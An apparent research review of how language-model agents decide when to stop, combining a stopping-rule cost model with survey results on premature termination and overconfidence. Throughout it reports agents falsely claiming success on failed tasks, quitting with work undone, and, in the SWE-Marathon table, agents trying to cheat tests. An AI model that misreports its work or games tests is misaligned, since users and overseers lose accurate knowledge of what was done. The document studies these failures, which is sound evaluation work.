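The model also assumes the change will eventually come, so p rises even without evidence. If ρ were 5%, an agent that never ran a test would be 95% sure of success after 59 steps. That confidence would be wrong if the task were impossible, for instance because the source folder was read-only.

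The basic model also assumes that a new observation arrives at every step, but an agent often has to decide whether to make one. Veeravalli and Banerjee discuss extensions that limit the use of observations, but a simpler example shows why that decision matters.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose an agent has finished editing and can either report that the task is done or check it first. The probability that the task is done is p. A false completion costs the user 100, a repair costs 20 and a check costs 2. The check finds half of all faults and never reports a fault in finished work, and a repair always leaves the task done. The expected losses are:

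- **Report now:** 100(1 − p)
- **Check once, repair any fault found, then report:** 2 + (1 − p)(0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100), or 2 + 60(1 − p)

The check pays if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Writing L for the cost of a false completion, r for a repair and c for a check, the condition is:

c < (1 − p) × 0.5 × (L − r)

With these numbers, the right side is 40(1 − p), so the agent should stop checking once p reaches 0.95.

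If p is 0.60, reporting immediately has an expected loss of 40 and checking first has an expected loss of 26, so the check reduces the expected loss by 14. If the check finds nothing, p rises to 0.75 and another check is worthwhile. As long as each new check finds half of the faults that earlier ones missed, further clean checks raise p to 0.86, 0.92 and then 0.96, which is above the threshold for reporting. The agent should report after the fourth clean check, or as soon as it has found and repaired a fault. This plan has an expected loss of 16.3. Looking one step ahead is enough because the problem is monotone. A clean check raises p and a repair raises it to 1, so p never falls back below the threshold.

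The confidence p at which an agent should stop depends on how many of the remaining faults the next check would find. If the agent could only rerun the same deterministic test, it should report at p = 0.75, because the second run would cost 2 and find nothing new. A different check that found 10% of the remaining faults would be worth running only while p was below 0.75, but one that found 90% would be worth running until p reached 0.97. So an agent that stops at 75% confidence may be careless, or it may have no useful checks left.

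Mathematicians have studied a similar problem in proofreading. Each reading costs a fixed amount, and so does each misprint that reaches the printer. A proofreader who looks one step ahead stops when the misprints that the next reading is expected to find would cost no more than the reading itself. Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky found in *Stopping rules for proofreading* (1982) that this rule is optimal in many important cases when the number of misprints follows a binomial distribution. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* points out that deciding when to stop testing software for bugs is the same problem.

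If the number of misprints in a manuscript follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, a proofreader can work out the best number of readings in advance. Suppose the average is eight misprints, each reading has a 50% chance of catching each remaining misprint, and a missed misprint costs five times as much as a reading. The proofreader should read the manuscript five times, however many misprints turn up, because finding more doesn't change the number expected to remain. An agent rarely knows the average number of faults so precisely, so finding several should usually raise its estimate of how many remain.

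### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken costs

An agent can apply the checking rule correctly and still stop too early because its estimate of p is wrong. Suppose it estimates p at 0.97 when the true value is 0.60. It calculates that a check would prevent an expected loss of 1.2 and cost 2, so it reports immediately. At the true value of p, that check would have been worth 14, and the full series of checks would have been worth 23.7.

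Another agent might have accurate beliefs but count a false completion as a loss of 50 instead of 100. A check then seems worthwhile to it only if 2 is less than 15(1 − p), so it stops once p reaches 0.87 instead of 0.95. An agent that weighted false completions correctly but counted a check as a loss of 4 instead of 2 would also stop too early, at 0.90.

In this example, the mistaken belief does far more damage than counting only half of L. Starting from 0.60, the agent that counts half of L still runs up to three checks and reports completion at 0.92, which raises the expected loss only from 16.3 to 17.0. It would skip the first check only if it counted a false completion as a loss of 30 or less. Undercounting L would matter more if each check added more to the loss. If a check added 10, running the first one would still lower the expected loss by 6 overall, but this agent would skip it.

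The two mistakes also need different remedies. If an agent reports 97% confidence on tasks it completes 60% of the time, a developer can adjust the forecasts or give the agent better evidence. If an agent stops at 92% confidence and is right 92% of the time, its forecasts need no adjustment, so the developer would have to change how much weight it gives to false completions or set the threshold outside the agent.

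Researchers can't tell these mistakes apart just by observing when an agent stops. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, proved that in their models any pattern of thresholds over time is optimal for some schedule of time costs. An early stop could therefore reflect either overconfidence or a high cost of continuing. To determine which, researchers also need the agent's stated probabilities and the true outcomes.

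Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making*, propose a test that uses only decisions, decision times and the true answers. If a decision-maker uses its evidence optimally, then among the cases where it gives the same answer, the time it took does not help predict whether that answer is right. A decision-maker that set its evidence thresholds too low would still pass, as would one that started out too confident, since that only changes the distance to each threshold. A failure would therefore point to a problem in how the decision-maker weighs evidence during the search. In this form, the test requires a fixed truth and a continuous flow of evidence, but an agent changes its own work and receives test results in separate chunks.

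## How often agents stop early

Studies from 2026 put false success at 3% to 76% of failed runs, and premature termination at 8% to 71%. The ranges are wide partly because agents vary a great deal, and partly because the studies count different things and give agents very different amounts of time. None of the studies asked the agents how sure they were, so the counts don't show whether overconfidence caused these failures.

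### Reports from 2025

Researchers named the problem before they measured it closely. In March 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which lists 14 ways teams of language-model agents fail, including premature termination and failing to recognize when to stop.

A month later, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI released *PaperBench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often quit early, saying that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers then built a version of the agent that could not end its run early and was prompted to work in small steps. With this version, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and that of o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

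These models are long out of date, and the prompts also changed, so the gains may not all come from removing the exit. But the results suggest that some models lost a large part of their score by stopping early, and that forcing an agent to continue may not help if it was failing for another reason.

### Customer service and everyday apps

In June 2026, Advani counted false successes in two large collections of runs published by other groups. The first contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. The agent changes flights, handles returns or fixes phone problems, and a program compares the final state with what the task required.

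The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of those (36%), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In 753, it admitted failure, passed the customer to a human or asked whether to go ahead. The rest were unclear. This classification was based on phrases in the messages. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5%.

The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Two Claude models did so in 30–35% of theirs, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 in about 40–50%. All eight models date from late 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones have replaced most of them.

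The type of task mattered even more. False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks (15 of 442). In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, so a customer who sees that the phone still has no signal can object when the agent says it is fixed.

That explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because only one of the three domains works this way, and that domain also has different tasks and tools. Advani treats the 3% as an observation to follow up, not as proof that a second observer prevents false claims.

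The second collection comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent records success or failure in a database, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict, it recorded success in 1,425, or 76%. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. These runs used 2024 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

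Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures at the lowest difficulty level, 76% at the middle level and 70% at the highest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On hard tasks, they made 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before admitting failure. Many of the false claims on easy tasks therefore look like hasty stops, while those on hard tasks often followed a long search.

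The 88% is a share of failures, and agents presumably failed fewer of the easy tasks, so easy tasks don't necessarily produce the most false successes overall.

### Robot-arm tasks and GPT-6 Astra

Lyu and colleagues provide the most recent figures, including results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. They tested nine agents, each a specific combination of model and harness, on 25 simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and hanging up a mug. Each agent attempted every task three times and had to judge the outcome from camera images, contact readings and the robot's position.

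| Agent | Tasks completed (of 75) | Correct claims | False successes | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 55 | 68 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (benchmark's harness) | 37 | 50 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 34 | 42 | 11 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 12 | 9 | 54 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 11 | 23 | 6 | 46 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 55 |
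| Kimi K3 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 70 |

Correct claims include honest reports of failure. Only GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 in Claude Code reported failure on a task they had completed, once each.

Three of GPT-6 Astra's 57 claims of success were false (5%), compared with 27% of Opus 5's in either harness. Most of that difference comes from Astra failing less often. If Astra had falsely claimed success in 34% of its failures, as Opus 5 did in the benchmark's own harness, about 11% of its success claims would have been false. The further drop from 11% to 5% reflects more honest reporting, since Astra admitted 14 of its 20 failures and Opus 5 admitted 14 of 38. That part of the difference could be luck, because Astra had only 20 failures.

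For models lower in the table, a small number of false successes isn't a sign of good judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 had only one, but it rarely claimed success at all. Gemini 3.6 Flash ended about half of its attempts itself, and 19 of its 37 claims of success were false.

### Patient cases left unfinished

Vasudevan and colleagues tested directly whether agents stop with work left to do. They ran 14 models three times on each of 47 simulated patient cases, for 1,974 runs. In one case, a patient with two insurers needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order the walker, all without a checklist of the required outcomes.

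Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs. In 744 of the other 1,053 runs (71%), the agent called `finish` while required work was still open, and only 219 runs reached the limit of 150 actions. The agents had usually done some of the work, since only 3% of the early finishes came before any attempt to change something, such as placing an order. Before including a case, the researchers ran a program to confirm that every required outcome could be reached using only the tools and information an agent would have.

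Most of these early finishes did not end with a clear but false claim of success. Reviewers who didn't know the model or the result read the agents' closing summaries and judged that agents clearly claimed completion in 717 of them. Of those claims, 233 (32%) were false. Even if all 233 came from early finishes, they would make up less than a third of the 744. In 34% of the summaries, agents described a mixture of finished and unfinished work, which at least warns the user.

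The two are hard to tell apart. The first two reviewers had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other reviewers settled their disagreements.

When Claude Opus 5 clearly claimed to have finished, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. As with the robot arm, part of this difference comes from ability, because Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 82% of its runs and Haiku 4.5 did so in 14%.

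The 32% would be higher under a stricter definition of a finished case. In 254 of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, the agent broke a rule, most often by acting without a required permission, such as the patient's consent. An agent that reported one of those cases as properly handled would also have been wrong.

A further experiment suggests that agents often stopped because they didn't know what to do next. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route known to work. The share of runs that met every requirement, including the rules, rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. Without the route, Gemini 3.7 Flash had left 87 runs incomplete. All of them ended before the action limit, so allowing more actions would not have helped.

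### The same count as a share of different totals

The 616 false successes in customer service are 36% of failures but 6% of all runs, because the agents completed most of their tasks. The table below shows the same shares for the other studies.

| Tasks | Share of failures with a clear verdict from the agent | Share of all failures | Share of success claims | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
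| Customer service | 45% | 36% | about 7% | 6% |
| Everyday apps (2024 models) | 76% | 49% | 71% | 41% |
| Robot arm | 51% | 15% | 30% | 11% |
| Patient cases | not available | 22% | 32% | 12% |

Two rows depend on assumptions. The 7% for customer service is based on the assumption that every successful conversation ended with a claim of success, which Advani did not check. The row for everyday apps covers the 3,510 runs by the two agent designs that could report failure. Runs without a verdict, in which Advani says the agent stopped partway through, are counted as failures.

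The choice of column can reverse a comparison. False success made up 36% of failures in customer service but only 15% in the robot-arm tasks. Yet 30% of the robot-arm agents' success claims were false, compared with 7% of the customer-service agents' claims. The comparison reverses because the robot-arm agents failed 73% of their attempts, compared with 18% for the customer-service agents, and so had far fewer true successes to report.

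The first column comes closest to measuring honesty, because it leaves out runs in which the agent never gave a verdict and doesn't depend on how often agents succeed. By that measure, the two groups are similar, at 45% and 51%. But it can miss improvements. If a new model fails half as often but still claims success in 45% of its failures, users will receive half as many false reports even though the first column stays the same.

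At the rate of about 6% in the last column, a company's customer service agent would end about 620 of every 10,000 conversations with a false assurance. The company would also struggle to find these conversations by having another model read the transcripts, since the judges that Advani tested were poor at spotting false claims.

### Reporting too soon or not at all

Chen and colleagues' tests in simulated houses show why a single success rate is a poor measure of stopping. The two models compared earlier, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, left the house in the required state about equally often (W), but their scores for also reporting correctly (B) differed by 19.7 points.

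InternVL lost most of its points by running out of steps without reporting, which happened in 66% of its tasks, so that gap does not measure early stopping. Doubao, which had the higher B score, filed more false reports. It filed them in 37% of tasks, compared with at most 16.5% for InternVL, given InternVL's other results. About half of Doubao's reports were wrong.

Other models filed false reports much more often. GPT-5.4 did so in 54% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, in 70%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25%. Some of these false reports were misreadings rather than early stops, because an eighth of the tasks only ask the agent to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it is on or off.

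Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false success claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent may have misjudged the scene, or that it may report success to exit the task, whatever its state. In the second case, the agent would be stopping early without believing it had finished.

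By contrast, for all ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, correct reports of success came on average less than two steps after the agent reached the goal.

The agents in these tests normally get no confirmation that an action worked. An agent might try to open a drawer that is out of reach and see only an unchanged picture. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether agents would report more accurately if they had better information about their actions. After each action, they told the agent whether it had been too far from the object and whether something had blocked its path. These signals did not indicate whether the task was done. The table shows the changes in percentage points for five of the ten models.

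| Model | Required state reached (W) | Also reported correctly (B) | False reports | Steps ran out with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more tasks and reported nearly all of the extra ones correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 10.8 steps instead of 6.8 and made far fewer false reports, but its number of correct reports barely rose. More of its runs ran out of steps without a report, which explains only part of the drop in false reports. InternVL ran into fewer obstacles but still failed to report about as often as before.

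Some models had trouble carrying out the task but reported well once they could do it. Others could detect that an action had failed but still could not tell when they had finished.

### When time runs out first

On the longest tasks, many agents never reach the point of deciding to stop. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software. Each run was limited to 90 minutes. A hidden grader gave partial credit from 0 to 1, and a task counted as solved at 0.95.

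Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that score. Li and colleagues break down 660 of the unsolved runs by how they ended. In 518 (79%), time ran out while the agent was still working, and in 124 (19%), the agent stopped by itself. The rest ended in technical errors.

Early exits look rare here because few agents got to choose when to stop. At least 71% of the runs that agents chose to end stopped before the task was solved. That minimum assumes that agents chose to end all 50 solved runs, which would make 124 of 174 voluntary endings early. The same calculation gives at least 45% for the patient cases, where agents ran out of actions much less often. These tasks are also much harder, so an agent that stopped at a random time would usually be wrong.

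When Kimi K2.7 Code stopped early, its average partial score was 0.51, compared with 0.11 for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Li and colleagues call an early exit with a score of at least 0.75 a "false finish", and found 14 of them. Seven were on the same task, each by a different model, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since so many models stopped at nearly the same point, the task probably looks finished before it is. The label depends only on the score, though, not on what the agent claimed.

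In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set even longer tasks, including writing a C compiler and building a working copy of Slack. They estimate that the tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and they gave agents two to ten hours. None of the 13 agents they tested succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

They then had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed runs on ten of the 20 tasks and identify the main cause. After they set aside technical crashes and unclear cases, 526 failures remained:

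| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted work was wrong or broken | 219 | 42% |
| Time ran out | 165 | 31% |
| The agent tried to cheat the tests | 81 | 15% |
| The agent stopped prematurely | 40 | 8% |
| The agent's own checks were inadequate | 21 | 4% |

Many failures came from running out of time, but these were not the largest group. The 8% for premature termination also covers a much narrower category than the 71% in the patient cases. Each failure got only one label, and that label was premature termination only if there was no sign of cheating and neither broken work nor poor checking explained the failure better.

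Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 show how small the difference between premature termination and inadequate checking can be. In one, the agent submitted a compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests, which Desai and colleagues class as premature termination. In the other, the agent wrote its own tests for a WebAssembly interpreter, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted work that failed the stricter official tests. That run is classed as inadequate checking, although the agent also stopped with required work undone.

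The patient-case study counted every unfinished run that the agent chose to end. Applying that rule here could raise the share from 8% to as much as 69%, which would include every failure outside the timeout group. The true figure is probably lower, because some runs with broken work may also have run out of time.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the remaining difference comes from the size of the budget relative to the task. In the patient cases, 13 of the 14 models averaged fewer than 100 of their 150 actions, so most runs left room for the agent to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues repeatedly tested their tasks on one strong model with a 90-minute limit, adjusting them until they were hard for it. Of their 17 models, 16 averaged about 70 to 93 minutes per run. With a longer limit, some of the timeouts would have become successes and others early exits, but nobody knows in what proportion.

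An agent that performs one operation per tool call can also appear less prone to early stopping because the harness cuts it off when it reaches the call limit. In the robot-arm tasks, four of the nine agents usually packed several operations into one short program, which counted as a single call. They reached the limit in 6% of attempts, compared with 57% for the other five.

The harness may explain part of the high timeout rate in the command-line tasks. Li and colleagues ran all but one of their models in a harness called Terminus 2. Desai and colleagues audited 83 timeouts, and 63 of them came from the seven of their 13 agents that used Terminus 2. In that harness, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Repeating a call can be useful if the files have changed in between, but much of this repetition probably wasted time.

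Tasks also differ in how clearly they show that work remains. Most of Desai and colleagues' tasks come with visible tests, and a failing test gives the agent a reason to continue. The agents handling patient cases had to discover the required steps by asking others, so they had no such signal for steps they never heard about. Results from the everyday apps fit the same pattern. False success made up 65% of failures with a verdict in Amazon tasks, where the agent must place an order or make a payment, but 94.5% in Spotify tasks. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change. None of the studies tested the effect of such signals by showing and hiding the same one on the same task.

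Some models stop much sooner than others. In the patient cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash used 46 actions on average, while Inkling averaged 127 and reached the action limit in 54% of its runs. Both had the same tools, the same limit and a running count of the actions they had left. Despite taking more actions, Inkling achieved all the required outcomes in only 8% of its runs, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

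## How well agents judge their own success

When researchers asked agents how likely their work was to be right, the agents nearly always overestimated, often by more than 30 percentage points. Their ability to tell successes from failures varied much more. In one study of coding tasks they did little better than guessing, but in a study of web research they reached an AUROC of 0.85.

### Where a confidence score comes from

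Researchers get a confidence score in four main ways:

- They ask for a probability. The agent can state it during the run, or a separate call to the same model can give it afterwards. This is cheap and works with any model.
- They look at token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and spreading it over many tokens suggests doubt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that most commercial models don't give developers access to these numbers.
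- They run the task several times and measure how often the answers agree. Ten runs cost ten times as much, and agreement is hard to define when the result is a large code change instead of a short answer.
- They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's internal states. This requires access to those states and a set of past runs with known outcomes.

A small model's token probabilities can predict its success better than its stated confidence does. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments. The model's stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.58, and its token probabilities did better in all three environments.

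A model's internal states can also hold information that its output doesn't reflect. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, studied models built to make an agent's quick decisions, such as whether to stop or continue. In some phone tasks, the agent's log listed the last step as successful, whether or not it had worked. The models' own scores separated real successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, while a probe of their internal states reached 0.74 to 0.79.

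### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin, they take the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more runs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average forecast in bin b|

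Here n_b is the number of runs in bin b and N is the total. Agent C from the earlier example forecast 90% for six jobs and completed five, a gap of 7 points. It forecast 80% for four jobs and completed one, a gap of 55 points. With one bin for each forecast value, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.26.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. The choice of bins can change an agent's ECE. Agent B's is 0.39 if its 90% and 95% forecasts go into separate bins and 0.33 if they share one.

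Matsnev measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, on five benchmarks: online shopping, household tasks described in text, copies of 11 real websites, and altered versions of the first two in which half of the requests lacked a necessary detail. GPT-5.1 attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each of three prompts, and its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. GPT-5.1 and the other four models were overconfident on every benchmark with every prompt.

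Part of the gap may arise because Matsnev's confidence score is meant to measure whether the agent's latest action makes progress, and an action can make progress in a run that later fails. The difference between progress and success should matter less at the last step, which Matsnev used for these figures.

GPT-5.1's scores could still help rank attempts by their likelihood of success. On the standard shopping tasks, its final confidence had an ECE of 0.26 to 0.48, depending on the prompt, but an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90. On the copied websites, the AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73.

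Models can judge their own answers better on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Two scored better than a human tester on a measure that rewards both calibration and discrimination, but several models scored worse than a calibrated random guesser.

### Estimates before, during and after coding work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most detailed test of self-assessment in coding. Three models attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must change a large existing program. The changes average 107 lines across four files. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success.

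The copies that made estimates before the work saw only the task and the existing code. Those estimating during the work read the record of the run when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Those estimating afterwards saw the task and the finished code change, called a patch. Some of these had to judge whether the patch was correct, while others had to look for bugs before giving a probability. The copies could read files but could not run code or tests.

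The table shows each model's average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far above the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

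The AUROC figures are imprecise because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. For estimates made after the work, the 95% confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. The reviewers may have been guessing or may have had modest ability, but an AUROC as high as 0.85 is very unlikely.

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. The differences are well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch made the reviewing models more confident. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know an exact internal name. Another copy of the model estimated 82% after seeing a neat patch, but the patch failed.

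Estimates made during the work fell as the run went on. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The drops were similar in successful and failed runs, although estimates should have risen in the successful ones if the models had been adding up useful evidence, as in the diffusion model. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

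### Lowering every estimate or spotting the failures

GPT-5.2-Codex's falling confidence improved its calibration. Its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. An overconfident model can become better calibrated just by lowering every estimate. If it subtracts 30 points from each one, their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. To get better at telling successes from failures, it has to lower its estimates more for the failures.

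Kaddour and colleagues found that looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but in different ways. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that didn't, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. Standard recalibration, which adjusts the ordinary estimates using known outcomes, had an expected calibration error (the average gap between estimated and actual success rates) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs.

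The other two models may have learned something from the search. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failed ones, and Claude by 8 and 16, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). One failed patch shows how the search can help. It added a single line so that a library catalog would return a new identifier. An ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that it was correct, while a reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out and estimated 25%. Reviews that looked for bugs cost about twice as much, $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

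The overconfidence doesn't seem to come from models favoring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Since GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the 100 tasks, both models may have been responding to a real difference in quality.

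### Confidence in research tasks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) found much better discrimination at the end of a run. Five open-weight models answered questions that required long web searches, in English (BrowseComp) and Chinese (BrowseComp-zh), and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model tried each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step.

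The confidence agents stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, with a range of 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was generally a better predictor of success than token probabilities. In a comparison on two of the models, agreement across the eight runs did better than stated confidence only on Humanity's Last Exam.

None of the five signals the researchers tracked had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining the signals didn't help. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

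Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching, in which agents abandon one line of search for another. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The last combination led it to Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. The early scores described searches it had given up.

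Phrases such as "let me try a different approach" appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, which switched approach 8.5 times on average. In the five steps before the last switch, the agent's confidence had almost no correlation with the final result (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. This fits the explanation, but the correlation may also have risen because the agent has more evidence near the end of a run.

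The wording of the question could also have made the early scores less informative, because agents in the main experiment rated whether the next search would find something useful, not whether their final answer would be right. The researchers therefore asked one model directly how likely its final answer was to be correct, and the scores were again weak until the end.

The research agents were overconfident, although their confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones well. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while only 31% of the runs succeeded. Their final expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34, close to the 0.37 that Kaddour and colleagues found for Claude's reviews of finished patches. The coding reviewers' confidence was far worse at showing which attempts had failed.

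Li, Yu and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One method paused the agent whenever its confidence fell below 80% and made it reconsider its plan. The other checked confidence only at the final answer. If it was below 90%, the method restarted the task and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, allowing up to ten attempts. For both models and on all three benchmarks, restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps. But a restart also clears the history and steers the agent away from its previous answer, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better confidence signal.

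### Hard tasks and failed attempts

A predictor can get a high AUROC by recognizing which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell whether a particular attempt worked. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in only one of ten. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance would get an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any of the attempts. Its AUROC within each task would be 0.50.

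In the larger collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind the AUROC compared attempts at different tasks or by different models. Among attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictions were close to chance. These predictions used signs such as error messages and repeated actions, not stated confidence. Probes of internal states did no better, with an average AUROC of 0.51.

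For weaker agents, predictions improved as the run went on. In one collection, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. But for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger coding model, it stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level. Across 17 other models, the failures of more capable models also tended to be harder to predict.

Hathidara found a similar limit after training the small Qwen model to match its stated confidence to the outcomes of its own runs. The model's ECE on the household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It could recognize from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

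In Wald's terms, knowing how hard a task is helps the agent choose a starting point. To decide whether to stop, it also needs evidence about the work it has just done. The research agents seem to have had such evidence, because they could judge a question's difficulty from the start but their confidence became informative only near the end. When Li, Yu and colleagues grouped the BrowseComp questions by difficulty for one model, the AUROC five steps after the last switch was 0.74 to 0.82 within each group.

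Run length can also make confidence scores look better than they are. Failed runs in the household tasks were usually longer, and one common method multiplies the scores from every step, which makes longer runs look less certain. When Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's scores with random numbers, this method still gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the stated confidence of four models did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

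### Why the coding and research results differ

Final confidence can still be useful on coding tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested three of their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and final confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. Confidence halfway through a task already had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. They suggest that coding agents switch direction less often because their commands change files, which makes it harder to start again.

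In one version of the research experiment, a separate copy of the model read the run and estimated the chance of success. Its estimates also became much more informative at the end, so using a separate copy doesn't explain the weak results of Kaddour and colleagues either.

A more likely reason is that the reviewers of finished patches had too little evidence. They saw the patch but not the run that produced it, and they couldn't test it, whereas an agent working at a command line has seen what its own commands did. Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the copies that made estimates during the work did read the run, and at the 75% point their AUROC was still only 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.52 for Claude.

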